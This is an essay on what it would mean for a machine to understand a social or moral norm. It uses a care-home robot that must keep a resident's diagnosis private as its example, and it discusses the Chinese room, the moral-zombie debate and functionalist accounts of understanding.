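# Judging whether a machine understands a social or moral situation

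## What it could mean for a machine to understand a situation

Philosophers, cognitive scientists and AI researchers disagree about what would settle whether a machine understands what it deals with or merely produces suitable outputs. Some hold that a machine understands if it has the right internal states and people can check that it has them. Others require conscious experience, or meaning that belongs to the machine itself. Still others think it is enough that the people around the machine take it to understand. The difficulty is older than computers. *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* (2026), a preprint, discusses the question about machines alongside the same question about animals and infants. The question becomes pressing when a machine works as a carer, therapist or teacher, because it then has to understand a social or moral situation and its mistakes affect someone.

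### A robot that has to keep a secret

Suppose a care home has a robot that brings residents their medicine, chats with them, and has records of every resident's diagnosis. A norm is a rule of conduct that a community expects its members to follow in given contexts. The norm for these records is that the robot must not mention a resident's diagnosis in front of a visitor unless the resident consents or there is an emergency. A nephew sitting at his aunt's bedside asks the robot what her tablets are for, and the robot replies that he should ask his aunt.

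That is the right reply, but we can infer very little from it about how the robot arrived at it. The programmers may have installed a filter that blocks the names of diseases whenever the camera detects a face that is not on the staff list. A robot with this filter would follow the norm in ordinary circumstances. But it would also announce in front of the nephew that it is time for the insulin, which reveals the diabetes without naming it. It would stay silent even after the aunt had said she wanted her nephew to know. If she collapsed, it would withhold the diagnosis from a paramedic who needed it, because the paramedic's face is not on the staff list.

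The programmers could patch each of these failures with another rule until the robot behaved well in every scene anyone had thought of. The robot might then understand the norm, or it might only be complying with a longer list of rules. Olson (2025), in *A Formal Theory of Norms*, a thesis on giving machines social and moral competence, complains that Google Assistant does not yet know "that, or why" it should not announce the weather to a sleeping owner. Knowing *that* it should not may be enough for compliance, but knowing *why* starts to matter when a case arises for which nobody wrote a rule.

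### Representation, functional, phenomenal, intentional

Much of the argument turns on four words that people use loosely.

A *representation* is a part of a system that stands for something else, usually something outside the system. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of an approaching cab, which you can hail or step away from because some state inside you stands for it. An internal representation is a state inside a system that carries information about something and that the system uses as standing for that thing. The rings in a tree stump carry information about the tree's age, but they aren't representations in this sense because only the forester who counts them uses that information, not the tree. If the robot stores a marker for "visitor present" and the program that picks its replies reads the marker, the marker qualifies. An entry in a log file that only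 technicians open is more like a tree ring. Representations can also be wrong. A robot that files a new nurse under "visitor" still represents her, but incorrectly.

A functional description defines a thing by the job it does. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2008) gives the example of a mousetrap, which is anything that traps or kills mice, whether it is made of wood, glue or plastic. Functionalism applies this idea to minds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004), functionalists identify a mental state by its causal relations to stimuli, other mental states and behaviour. The reference to other mental states separates functionalism from behaviourism, which equates a mental state with a tendency to behave in some way. A belief that it will rain makes someone fetch an umbrella only if they also want to stay dry. Similarly, "visitor present" should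 not silence the robot by itself, because its proper effect depends on what the robot's other states register about consent and emergencies. On the functional account, understanding consists in what a system's internal states do, whatever they are made of and whether or not the system feels them.

*Phenomenal* refers to how things feel. A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, as there is when you smell coffee or have a headache. In *Concepts of Consciousness*, Block admits that he can't give a non-circular definition of this and can only point to it. He also holds that phenomenal properties are distinct from functional ones, which he flags as the controversial part of his view. If he is right, a complete description of what the robot's states do would not settle whether the robot feels anything at the bedside. Functionalists who extend their theory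 to consciousness deny this.

*Intentional* is the most misleading of the four, because in philosophy it means "about something", not "on purpose". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* gives the example of Ava, who believes that the French politician Lionel Jospin is a Socialist. Her belief is about Jospin even if she has never seen him. A state can be both intentional and phenomenal. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that seeing a peach on the kitchen counter represents the peach and also has a certain feel. It is less clear that merely *believing* the peach is there feels like anything. Someone who denies that a robot "really" understands may mean that it feels nothing or that its states are not about anything, and these two objections need different replies.

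### What makes a target social or moral

The target is the particular thing that someone claims a system understands, such as the motion of a falling stone or the norm about diagnoses. The norm has several features that the motion lacks.

People's roles change what an utterance amounts to. Telling a nurse about the diabetes is a handover, but telling the nephew is a breach. Norms attach to these roles. In *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019) argue that no human community can exist without norms, so robots that enter one must conform to them too. They added that nobody at the time had a solid computational model of how people represent, activate and learn norms. Even the care-home norm, which fits into one sentence, has several parts. The robot may not mention the diagnosis in front of a visitor unless it has consent or there is an emergency,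 and in an emergency most people would say it has a duty to speak.

Understanding the situation also involves other people's beliefs and interests. The nephew may already know about the diabetes, or his aunt may wrongly think that he does. The robot therefore needs states that represent what people believe, including what they believe about each other's beliefs. Psychologists call this capacity "theory of mind". The aunt also has an interest in deciding who learns about her health. That interest is a good reason to call the norm moral, whereas a rule against pushing trolleys through the dining room at lunch is merely social. The border between moral and social norms is not sharp, and the robot has to respect both kinds.

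Norms also have exceptions. Malle, Scheutz and Austerweil (2015), in *Networks of Social and Moral Norms in Human and Robot Agents*, propose that the human norm system has four properties: flexible learning within a general logical format, structured representations, context-sensitive activation, and continuous updating. The bedside case illustrates the last two. The prohibition does not apply if the aunt consents, and she can withdraw on Tuesday the consent she gave on Monday.

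What the robot *ought* to say depends partly on what a community expects, unlike the distance a stone has fallen, which anybody can measure. The people who mark the robot's answers therefore first have to settle what the community expects.

### Naming the system, the target and the kind of understanding

The most systematic attempt to organize such questions is *Machine understanding*, a 2026 review article by Chen, Grimm and colleagues, who work in cognitive science, philosophy, computer science and psychology. It treats understanding as a relation between a system, S, and a target, T. The question "Does S understand T?" has no definite answer until someone specifies S and T and explains what "understand" means. The article's procedure has five steps, which apply to the care robot as follows.

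1. Name the system. Chen and colleagues distinguish a base system (a whole class, such as large language models), a trained system (one particular model after training), an embedded system (a trained model with access to tools, records or human instructions while it runs) and a distributed system (the model and its resources, including people, taken as one unit). The robot without access to the consent records cannot get the nephew's case right except by luck. The robot connected to the records might. It may also turn out that only the robot and the nurses together handle the norm properly.
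2. Name the target. "Privacy" is too broad. "The norm about mentioning diagnoses in front of visitors in this home" is something that people can examine.
3. Choose the notion of understanding: an internal model, an ability, or a combination. Decide also whether to add a requirement about the system's history or its experience.
4. Compare the claim with the evidence. If the tests included no emergencies, either run some or narrow the claim. This step often sends the assessor back to the first two.
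5. State whether S understands T.

The third step raises most of the philosophical questions. On a *model-based* account, understanding depends on a system's internal properties, such as its representations or algorithms. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, offers a current example that also takes performance into account. He holds that a system understands a property of its target when it contains a good enough internal model of that property. The model must follow real regularities, keep a stable link to the target, and yield predictions that people can rely on. He thinks that deep learning systems often meet this standard but fall short of the ideal of scientific understanding. The usual worry about model-based accounts is that a system might have the right internal state but fail to use it. Chen and colleagues imagine a person whose brain encodes Newton's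 law of gravitation but who commonly misapplies it. We would hesitate to say that this person understands the law.

On an *ability-based* account, understanding consists of what a system can do, regardless of how it does it. Most AI testing fits this account, since a benchmark (a standard set of test problems with a score) measures only performance. However, it is hard to infer from the observed performances that the system has an ability that extends to other cases. Scores also lose their value as evidence once developers start optimising for them.

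Either account can also require a certain causal history or certain experiences. Suppose a therapy program has learned about a patient, Alex. Another patient, Alex B., would have left the program in the same internal state but has never interacted with it. Anyone who feels that the program understands Alex but not Alex B. is counting history as part of understanding, because the two cases differ in nothing else. As for experience, perhaps nobody can truly understand a grieving person without knowing what grief is like. Chen and colleagues suspect that experience, where it matters, is more plausibly a necessary cause of understanding than the understanding itself. For example, one might have to feel love to build an adequate internal model of it, but the understanding would consist in having the model.

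### LOOK-UP and EQUATION

Chen and colleagues test each account on a pair of toy systems. Both receive a number of seconds and return the distance that an object falls in that time. LOOK-UP contains a finite table of observations, for one second, two seconds and so on, and reads off the entry. EQUATION computes the distance from the formula

d = ½ × g × t²

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared, and t is the time. For two seconds it returns about 19.6 metres. The formula ignores air friction, so on the times that LOOK-UP has in its table, the recorded observations can be more accurate than the calculation. On a particular test LOOK-UP gives the correct answer for 83% of the inputs and EQUATION for 76%.

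Two imaginary scientists accept all of these facts and still disagree about whether LOOK-UP or EQUATION has the deeper understanding of falling objects. Dr Benchmark picks LOOK-UP, on the view that performance on the test is at least part of what understanding is. Dr Decode picks EQUATION because it captures how distance depends on time, which is at best implicit in a table. Running the same test again won't resolve their disagreement, since they already agree about the scores.

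An ability-based account can also reach Dr Decode's verdict, without looking inside either system. If both systems are asked about a time missing from the table, EQUATION returns an answer and LOOK-UP has none. Someone who identifies understanding with the ability to *generalise* will therefore prefer EQUATION. The seven-point lead depends as much on which times the testers happened to include as on the systems themselves. A requirement about history complicates the comparison further. If LOOK-UP's entries are real measurements, the table has a direct link to actual falling objects, air friction included, and it may deserve credit for understanding something narrow.

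We can imagine the same pair in the care home. One robot works from a list of past incidents and the approved response to each. The other works out its reply from who is present, whether the resident has consented, and whether anyone is in danger. The first robot could easily score higher on a test drawn from that home's own history, because its list includes local facts that the second robot's general rule leaves out, such as the daughter's legal authority over her mother's care. Those facts are the equivalent of air friction. The second robot would probably do better with a visitor who resembles nobody on the list.

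### What constitutes understanding, and what is only evidence for it

The quarrel between the two scientists, like the rest of the subject, depends on the distinction between what constitutes understanding and what is evidence of it. Something *constitutes* understanding if having it is all or part of what it is to understand. Something is *evidence* of understanding if it gives a reason to believe that the understanding is there. Dr Benchmark treats the test score as constituting understanding, while Dr Decode treats it as evidence.

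Whether a finding counts as part of a machine's understanding or only as evidence of it depends on the account. Suppose the care robot answers well in a wide range of scenes. On an ability-based account, those answers are a sample of the understanding itself. On a model-based account, they are only indirect evidence about the robot's internal states, however many scenes are tested. Now suppose that engineers find a state inside the robot that tracks consent and guides its replies. That state is part of the understanding on a model-based account. On an ability-based account it is evidence, and it is useful because it gives a reason to expect good answers in scenes that nobody has tried.

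People switch between the two categories without noticing when they apply human tests to machines. A high score in the bar exam counts towards a licence to practise law because people who score well usually have the knowledge and abilities that the work requires. Chen and colleagues note that GPT-4, a language model from 2023, can score within the top 10%. It has no legal experience and may lack the general ability that the exam picks up in humans, so its score may not support the same inference. Chen and colleagues also imagine four scientists who argue over whether a system understands anxiety. One argues from decoded internal layers, one from benchmark results, one from the training history and one from a description of the system's experience or lack of it. They will talk past one another unless they say which account of understanding they hold.

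Chen and colleagues say that they don't defend any single account. They think the useful choice depends on what the system is for. If it is a tool, performance may be all that matters. If researchers study the system to learn from it, internal models matter more, and if it is a social partner, history and experience plausibly matter more. This is sensible, but the care home manager still has to decide which account to use, because the robot is a tool when it carries the tablets and something like a social partner when it chats with the aunt.

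### Three standards for the care robot

The manager could reasonably apply any of three standards. Under the functional standard, the robot understands the norm if it has internal representations of the visitor, the consent and the emergency, if these guide what it says, and if people can verify both points. To verify them, people check by a stated procedure that a representation stands for what its designers or researchers claim and that it guides what the system does. This standard adds to a model-based account the requirement that the model affect behavior, which answers the worry about idle states that have no effect. Verification is only evidence of understanding. If the right representations guide the robot on Tuesday and the engineers first check on Wednesday, the robot understood the norm on Tuesday, although nobody yet had good grounds for saying so.

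A stricter standard requires that the machine be phenomenally conscious, or that its symbols mean something to the machine itself and not just to the people who read them. The best-known argument that understanding requires more than the right processing is John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment about a man who answers Chinese messages by following a rule book. The most lenient standard requires only perceived understanding, which observers attribute to a machine based on its behaviour. An example is a moral version of Alan Turing's test, in which people try to tell a machine's moral answers from a person's.

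The choice between these standards has to come first, because it determines what any later finding will count as. The next step is to test behaviour, which needs no access to the robot's internals and can reveal failures that suggest which internal states to look for. The third is to inspect those states, and the fourth is to check the inspection, since the methods for reading a system's internal states can mislead. A verdict has a basis only after all four steps, and it covers only one system and one target. For example, a robot that handles diagnoses faultlessly may still tell a nephew what his aunt says about him after he has gone home.

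## Whether to require experience or meaning of the machine's own

A care home manager who wants more from the robot than the right internal machinery may want its states to be about visitors and consent for the robot itself, or she may want it to feel something. A machine could meet either demand without the other. Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, gives undirected anxiety as an example of a mental state that isn't about anything. A machine with only that state would have experience but understand nothing. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, gives the example of believing that Switzerland is a country, a belief that is about something but doesn't plausibly feel like anything to hold. A machine with many such beliefs might understand a good deal without feeling anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* notes that a program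 might create understanding without consciousness, and that a robot might be conscious without understanding any language.

### The Chinese room, premise by premise

Searle's example was a program by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned, and he storms out of the restaurant without paying. If you ask people whether he ate the hamburger, they say no, although the story doesn't say. Schank's program could answer such questions too, because it contained information about what happens in restaurants. Enthusiasts concluded that the program literally understood the story.

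Searle imagines doing the program's work by hand. He sits in a locked room and knows no Chinese. People outside pass him three batches of Chinese writing, with English rules for matching the characters by shape. Unknown to him, they call the batches a script, a story and questions, and they call the characters he sends back answers. The English rules are the program. Eventually his answers are as good as a native speaker's. He also answers English questions about English stories. To the people outside, his answers in both languages seem equally good, but he understands only the English stories.

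The argument runs as follows.

1. If running a certain program were enough for understanding Chinese, anything that ran it would understand Chinese.
2. Searle, in the room, runs the program.
3. Searle, in the room, doesn't understand a word of Chinese.
4. So running the program isn't enough for understanding Chinese.

Searle's argument doesn't depend on the details of Schank's program, so he extends the conclusion to every program. He explains that programs have syntax but no semantics, because their rules sort symbols by shape, and a symbol's shape doesn't determine what it is about. He also takes it to be an empirical fact that brain processes cause intentionality. He concludes that the brain doesn't produce intentionality by running a program, and that any machine with intentionality must have causal powers equal to the brain's.

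Searle accepts that machines can think. He says that we are such machines ourselves, and that Martians with brains made of other stuff might think too. But he denies that running a program is ever enough for thinking. He includes even a program that copies the firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. A man could do the same work by opening and closing valves in a huge system of water pipes, and Searle argues that neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese. If he's right about that, the argument also covers today's neural networks, since someone with enough time and paper could carry out their computations by hand.

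### The systems reply

Searle presented the Chinese room to several AI researchers and labelled their replies by where he had heard them. The Berkeley reply was that the man is only one component, and that the whole system (the man, the rule book, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols) understands Chinese.

Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and symbols, do all the calculations in his head, and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. His opponents can say that the man now contains two subsystems, one that understands English and one that understands Chinese. Searle replies that the two are not even remotely alike, because the English one knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that one squiggle follows another. He also objects that if an input, an output and a program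 in between were enough for understanding, his stomach would understand something, because we can describe digestion as information processing.

The memorising step doesn't rule out that some part of the man understands, even if he doesn't. A man's immune system can tell a virus from his own cells even if he has never heard of viruses. Searle would presumably say that the immune system "tells" them apart only metaphorically, and he may be right. But then his argument depends on the claim that the Chinese subsystem has nothing like a grasp of hamburgers, and he supports that claim by consulting the man, when the question is whether the subsystem understands. He accuses the systems reply of begging the question, but both sides seem to do so.

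The stomach example is a good objection to anyone who requires only inputs, outputs and a program for understanding. It is weaker against the functional account, which requires internal representations, because it isn't obvious that a stomach has any. It isn't obvious that the Chinese room has any either, since its only contact with hamburgers is through other people's sentences about them.

### Derived meaning and what sensors add

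When someone types "2 plus 2 equals?" into a computer and it prints 4, the 4 means four to the person who reads it. Searle holds that it means nothing to the computer, and that any intentionality a computer seems to have belongs to its programmers and users. Meaning that a symbol has only because people interpret it is called derived meaning. The care robot's marker for "visitor present" seems to be a clear case. An engineer chose the English words, and if she renamed the marker X17, the robot would behave exactly as before. The name therefore doesn't tie the marker to visitors, and we need to know whether anything else does.

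According to the robot reply, which Searle heard at Yale, a body could give a computer's symbols meaning. The computer would sit inside a robot with a camera and arms, so that its symbols respond to things in the world and help to move things around. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* links this reply to causal theories of reference, which hold that a word refers to a thing partly because the two are causally connected.

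Searle answers first that proponents of the robot reply, by adding causal relations with the world, concede that understanding takes more than manipulating symbols. That is true, but a functionalist can readily accept it. He then imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese characters he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he sends out move the arms, but he knows neither fact and is still manipulating symbols he doesn't understand.

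This again is about what the man knows, when the issue is what the robot's states are about. Memorising the rule book also helps Searle less here than it did before, because the man can't memorise the causal route that runs from the aunt's bedside through the camera to a symbol. Suppose a symbol appears when a visitor enters and disappears when the visitor leaves, and the robot doesn't mention diagnoses while the symbol is present. Someone who read the symbol as "the lights are on" would make false predictions about the robot. The symbols in a program that only exchanges text are open to more rival readings.

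But sensors alone don't determine what the marker means. The camera also sets off the marker when a new nurse walks in. If the marker means whatever sets it off, then it means something like "unfamiliar face", and the robot has made no mistake about the nurse. We can call it a mistake only if we say what the marker is for, and so far the only available purpose is the engineers'. This is roughly what Searle means when he says that our tools are extensions of our purposes.

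Consent raises a different difficulty, because it can't be seen. The robot learns of it from a record that a nurse typed in. That alone doesn't show that the robot's marker for consent has only derived meaning, because the night nurse also knows about the consent only from the day nurse, and nobody thinks her understanding is derived for that reason. Searle would say that the words mean something to the night nurse and that the record means nothing to the robot. He may be right, but that is the claim his Chinese room was supposed to establish, and the room, unlike the robot, had no camera and no residents to look after.

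Searle concedes that if a robot behaved like a human being over a wide enough range, we would find it irresistible to credit it with intentionality, until we learned that a formal program accounted for its behaviour. After that, he says, we would regard it as a clever dummy. If an engineer finds a state that tracks consent and guides what the robot says, a functionalist counts it as part of the robot's understanding, while Searle counts it as a reason to stop attributing understanding to the robot. They could agree about every detail of the mechanism and still disagree about whether the robot understands, so better tools for looking inside won't settle the matter.

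### Why moral understanding might need feeling

Most arguments for requiring experience come from a debate about *moral agency*, roughly the capacity to act for moral reasons and to be answerable for what one does. Understanding is only one part of moral agency, so some of these arguments concern whether a machine understands, and others concern whether anyone could blame it.

Himma, in *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*, breaks knowledge of right and wrong into four abilities. A moral agent must have concepts such as "wrong" and "permissible", grasp basic principles (that it is wrong to harm people without justification, for example), see which facts make a rule relevant, and apply the rule correctly to plain cases. Himma acknowledges that consciousness is not on this list, but he finds it reasonable to think that all four abilities presuppose it. His argument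 rests on accountability, because he holds that praise, censure and punishment are rational responses only to beings that can feel things like pride and shame. This is a good reason not to blame the care robot, but a poor reason to deny that it can tell when the privacy rule applies. Semler lists Himma among those who think that deliberation and understanding themselves require consciousness, and that stronger claim needs an argument that doesn't depend on blame.

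Rodogno (2016), as Semler reports, argues that using the concept *morally wrong* correctly requires a mastery of when certain emotions are appropriate. He compares it with the concept *red*. A blind woman with a device that identifies the light frequencies of everything she touches could make most of the inferences about colour that sighted people make. But she couldn't grasp why some colours are calming and others tiring, because those connections depend on what the colours look like. On this analogy, a robot without moral emotions could sort most acts into right and wrong and still miss part of what "wrong" means.

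*Moral zombies* (Véliz, 2021) makes the fullest case for requiring experience. In philosophy of mind, a zombie is physically identical to a person but has no experience. Véliz's moral zombies give to charity, respect rights and betray people just as we do, but they never feel pain, empathy or guilt. She thinks we can conceive of such creatures but not of their being moral agents, and she regards algorithms as partial versions of them. In her view, a moral agent's reasons have to matter to the agent. Suppose a woman asks a zombie to step off her foot because it hurts. If the zombie has never felt pain, Véliz doubts that it is responding to the woman's reason when it moves. Similarly, a robot that carries someone's shopping is following an instruction, because it has no idea what aching arms feel like. She writes that "entities that do not feel cannot value", and so they cannot act for moral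 reasons.

Véliz thinks empathy requires only some sense of what pleasure and pain are like, not the same experience. Someone who has never given birth, for example, can empathise with a woman in labour. So the care robot wouldn't need to have had diabetes or a nosy nephew, but it would need to have felt something unpleasant.

Véliz also says that you cannot persuade an algorithm, only program it. This now looks wrong as a claim about behaviour, since chatbots routinely change an answer when a user gives them a reason to. She could still say that the chatbot doesn't feel the force of the reason, but her argument would then depend entirely on that lack of feeling.

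### Semler's reply

Semler (whose doctoral thesis Véliz co-supervised) argues that a being without phenomenal consciousness could have all the capacities that moral agency requires. She still takes it as obvious that a moral agent needs *access consciousness*, meaning that information in one part of the system is available to others, such as memory and reasoning. This is a functional requirement that a zombie would meet.

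She starts with moral concepts. She thinks that having a concept is roughly being able to use it accurately and appropriately, though the bar may be high. Someone who can think that dogs are cute and cats are scary should also be able to think that cats are cute and dogs are scary. Someone with moral concepts should be able to tell moral norms from conventional ones. The hardest case for her is pain. She agrees that a being without experience would lack the first-person part of the concept, but points out that we use a third-person concept whenever we think about somebody else's pain. Such a being could still know that people want to avoid pain, that causing it is bad and that it changes how people act. She thinks this is enough for it to know its obligations.

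Semler argues against Rodogno that the blind woman does have the concept *red*, even if she can't make some inferences about it, and that few inferences are beyond the woman in principle. The woman can learn that blue calms people, and can learn why by studying the neural mechanism. The care robot could likewise learn that residents feel humiliated when their relatives hear about their continence pads, and work out that a hearing aid is a less delicate subject. But knowing this from a list of past complaints is different from predicting it for a new subject, and Rodogno could say that feeling is what lets people predict it so easily. Semler replies that it is an open empirical question whether a system can do this without feeling.

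Next comes responsiveness to moral reasons, which she divides into three parts.

- *Sensitivity*: the agent identifies the morally relevant features of a situation. People do this by sight and hearing, but also by deliberating in the abstract or by being told, and Semler thinks it doesn't matter how the information arrives.
- *Recognition*: the agent treats such a feature as counting for or against an action. In her example, Aleks can take a quick route home that will injure a bystander or a slow one that won't. He may notice the bystander without treating the injury as a reason to go the long way round.
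- *Regulative control*: the agent would have acted differently if the reasons had been different. Someone who is dividing money between two people should divide it differently on learning that one has robbed the other.

At the bedside, the robot would have to notice the nephew, treat his presence as a reason not to mention the diabetes, and speak if the aunt had consented. All of this can be tested. Véliz objects that a real agent *feels* the pull of a reason. Semler answers that this describes how people usually make moral decisions but doesn't show that they must make them that way. We sometimes act rightly against our feelings, and fear or self-interest often pulls us toward acting badly.

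### Hills's six abilities at the bedside

Someone could respond to moral reasons by following a very good rule book and still not understand them. Semler calls this a moral version of the Chinese room. To say what would be missing, she uses the philosopher Alison Hills's (2009) list of six abilities that go with understanding why something is so. In the robot's case, this means understanding why it would be wrong to mention the aunt's diabetes in front of her nephew. It would be wrong because the aunt has an interest in deciding who learns about her health, and hasn't agreed to his knowing.

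1. *Follow someone else's explanation.* A nurse explains why the robot should keep quiet, and it can answer questions about what she said.
2. *Explain it in one's own words.* The robot explains it to a trainee without repeating the nurse.
3. *Draw the conclusion from the reason.* Knowing only about the aunt's interest and her lack of consent, the robot works out that it shouldn't announce the insulin.
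4. *Draw a similar conclusion from a similar reason.* Another resident hides his debts from his daughter. The robot concludes that it shouldn't read his bank letter aloud while she is there.
5. *Given the conclusion, supply the reason.* Someone tells the robot that mentioning the diabetes would be wrong, and it picks out the aunt's interest and not, say, the noise.
6. *Given a similar conclusion, supply the similar reason.* Someone tells the robot that reading the bank letter aloud would be wrong, and it cites the resident's interest in his own finances instead of a rule about health.

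A robot that only blocks the names of diseases can't do any of these. One with a library of approved explanations might do fairly well on the diabetes itself. The bank letter is a better test, because nobody can store an answer for every similar case.

Semler says that none of the six abilities on Hills's list requires consciousness, and that seems right if we describe them as a tester would. But a critic can object that the list leaves out feeling from the start, and that really following an explanation of why humiliation matters takes more than answering questions about it. Semler takes this objection seriously and discusses Sliwa, who holds that moral understanding consists in knowing right from wrong, which people can do without being able to explain it, and that emotions give us a fuller grasp of what makes an act wrong. But Sliwa also allows that moral understanding can come by several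 routes, and Semler concludes that a being without feelings would have to use the routes that don't depend on them. Its understanding might be less rich, but she sees no reason it should fall below the level that moral agency requires.

### Psychopathy and autism

Both sides draw evidence from people whose emotional lives are unusual. Kennett argues that autistic people lack empathy but deliberate morally, so empathy can't be necessary. Aaltola separates *cognitive* empathy (representing what someone else feels) from *affective* empathy (feeling it with them). On this account, people with psychopathy have plenty of cognitive empathy but little affective empathy, and autistic people have the reverse. Since autistic people are moral agents and people with psychopathy seem not to be, Aaltola concludes that affective empathy is what matters. If that were right, the robot would lack the empathy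 that matters, because it has at best the cognitive kind.

Semler offers two other explanations. People with psychopathy may understand morality perfectly well but lack the motivation to act on it, which would make them bad moral agents rather than non-agents. Or they may fall short because many also have trouble governing their own conduct rationally. Either explanation blocks Aaltola's inference. Véliz reads the evidence the other way. She says that people with psychopathy can report what others consider wrong without any conviction of their own, and cites research linking callousness to reduced sensitivity to pain.

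This evidence is weak support for either side. Kennett describes autistic people as lacking empathy, while Aaltola describes them as having a lot of affective empathy, and both generalise about a very varied group. More importantly, everyone in these comparisons is conscious, including people with psychopathy, who can still feel a toothache. We can therefore learn at most what happens when a conscious person has little affective empathy, and a machine with no experience is a different case. Semler admits that her claim is partly speculative because no known being has moral understanding without consciousness. Her reply defeats an argument that feeling is necessary, but it doesn't establish that cognitive empathy is enough.

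Semler's other examples have the same limitation. She points out that a person can understand why it matters that someone is a refugee without having been one, and that we know it's wrong to make an octopus suffer although we can't imagine what its suffering is like. These are good examples against anyone who requires matching experience, but Véliz doesn't require it, and she can reply that we understand about the octopus because we have felt pain ourselves. Semler answers that such basic experience contributes surprisingly little to understanding. Mel has been sad, but that doesn't entitle her to say that she understands depression, and a depressed friend could fairly resent it if she did. Mel needs to learn about depression, and Semler sees no reason why only a creature that has felt something could learn about it.

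### Whether the zombie argument assumes its conclusion

Véliz's moral zombie behaves exactly as a moral agent would. She says that it isn't one because it lacks moral understanding, and that it lacks moral understanding because it has never felt pain. The last step assumes that understanding what it means to inflict pain requires having felt pain, which her opponents deny. The zombie illustrates this assumption but is not an independent reason to accept it.

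Semler's use of zombies isn't any better. She imagines one that has harmed somebody, can explain why that was wrong, and offers compensation. She can't see why its lack of feeling should stop us from holding it responsible. But a zombie is by definition a functional duplicate of a person, so whether people say it has moral understanding will depend on whether they already think such understanding is purely a matter of function or partly a matter of feeling.

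Véliz's examples from real machines have a different problem. A self-driving car can't decide to spend the day in the countryside, and a killer robot can't become a pacifist. She attributes such failures to a lack of sentience, but these machines also lack a function, the ability to reconsider their goals. To isolate the contribution of feeling, we would need a machine that has all the functions but no feeling, which is the zombie again.

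She considers the objection that functional equivalence should be enough. Her first answer is that we may never build an equivalent, because algorithms follow proxies for moral reasons. A program told not to make people cry would wrongly rule out vaccinating children. That is a real danger, but it would show up in the robot's behaviour, so a functionalist would count it against the robot too. Her second answer is that if we treat algorithms as moral agents, the people who design and deploy them will escape blame. This is a good reason to be careful about calling a robot responsible, but it has no bearing on whether the robot grasps why the aunt's diagnosis is private.

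A more modest claim survives. Experience probably gives people something that description leaves out, and how much this matters depends on the target. For the diagnosis norm, the robot needs to know that disclosure would hurt the aunt and roughly how much, but it doesn't seem to need to know exactly how the hurt feels. It's much less clear that knowing the facts about grief is enough for sitting with a resident whose husband died last week.

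### Competence without moral agency

One can also credit a machine with competent moral behaviour and still refuse to call it a moral agent. Semler (2025) does this in the thesis *On Artificial Moral Agency* without requiring consciousness for agency. She holds that AI systems could be moral agents in principle, but that existing ones aren't, because they lack mental states and so can't act intentionally, and because they have only a minimal level of the moral competence that agency requires. She bases this on large language models and on systems that learn by trial and error from rewards. She also argues that it is wrong to delegate moral decisions to AI systems even when their outputs are reliable and accurate, because what should have been a moral action then becomes mere behaviour.

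The care home manager can make the same distinction. She might conclude that the robot understands the norm about diagnoses and still insist that a nurse be responsible for every breach of it. Understanding one norm requires much less than being a moral agent, and she can deny that the robot is a moral agent without denying that it understands the norm.

### What each standard costs

Requiring experience is a problem because nobody knows how to measure it in a machine. Véliz admits she can't prove that algorithms aren't sentient, but adds that she can't prove that rocks aren't either. She puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims that algorithms are sentient, while Semler puts it on anyone who claims that moral agency needs consciousness. Assigning the burden of proof gives us a default assumption but no evidence about the machine.

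Partly for such reasons, some philosophers, including Behdadi and Munthe, propose redirecting the debate about artificial moral agents towards a normative approach. Véliz finds it unsatisfying to stop asking whether machines are truly moral agents, because the answer determines who has to take responsibility when something goes wrong.

A standard that nobody can apply may still be correct. Suppose the aunt woke this morning remembering no dream. No one will ever be able to find out whether she had one and forgot it, but either she did or she didn't. Similarly, understanding grief could require having felt something, even if no test will ever show whether a robot has. The manager can't use such a standard to choose between two robots, but she can avoid contradicting it by claiming only that the robot has functional understanding and leaving open whether there is more to understanding than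 that.

How hard it is to check whether a machine has meaning of its own depends on what that requires. If a causal connection with visitors and records is enough, engineers can check for it by tracing what sets off each marker and what the marker then does. If the machine needs causal powers equal to the brain's, as Searle thinks, they can't check until somebody finds out which of the brain's powers matter, and Searle doesn't say. He judges animals by their behaviour and by whether they are made of similar stuff to us, which doesn't help with silicon.

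If Searle or Véliz is right, the functional standard also has a drawback, because people who use it will sometimes credit a machine with understanding it lacks. But the manager would still have to ask the functional questions under either of their standards. Véliz says that sentience is necessary for moral agency, not that it is sufficient, and the aunt's nephew is sentient but may still tell the whole dining room about her insulin. Even if someone proved that the robot has feelings, the manager would need to find out whether it registers who is in the room and whether the aunt has consented.

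## What an internal representation must do to count as understanding

On the functional account, understanding consists in what a system's internal states do, so a state has to do more than hold the right information. A visitors' book records who is in the building, but nobody thinks it understands privacy. Sloman (1985), in *What Enables a Machine to Understand?*, starts from a similar contrast. Filing cabinets contain information, and copiers and card sorters are more active, but none of them understands anything. Sloman thinks even simple computers are different, because they use symbols to direct what they do.

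### Sloman's design requirements

Sloman rejects Searle's conclusion but agrees with him that words like "understand" don't refer to behaviour, and that it matters how a machine produces its behaviour. He imagines a programmer who anticipates all our questions and stores the answers in a huge table. The machine would pass our tests but might fail later ones, because no finite set of tests can show that it would pass a wider range. Indefinitely many statements of the form "if you had asked her that instead, she would have said this" are true of a person but false of the table. So to count as understanding, a machine must satisfy *design requirements* as well as behave appropriately.

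This argument is about reliability, so the care home manager can accept it without any view about what minds are. Unless she has some idea why the robot succeeded in the scenes she tested, she can't rely on it in scenes she hasn't tested.

Sloman also defines what a symbol means to a machine. Roughly, it means that P is true if, in certain contexts, it causes the machine to do certain things only when P is true. By this definition, the care robot's marker means that the aunt has consented if it causes the robot to discuss her diagnosis with visitors only when she has consented.

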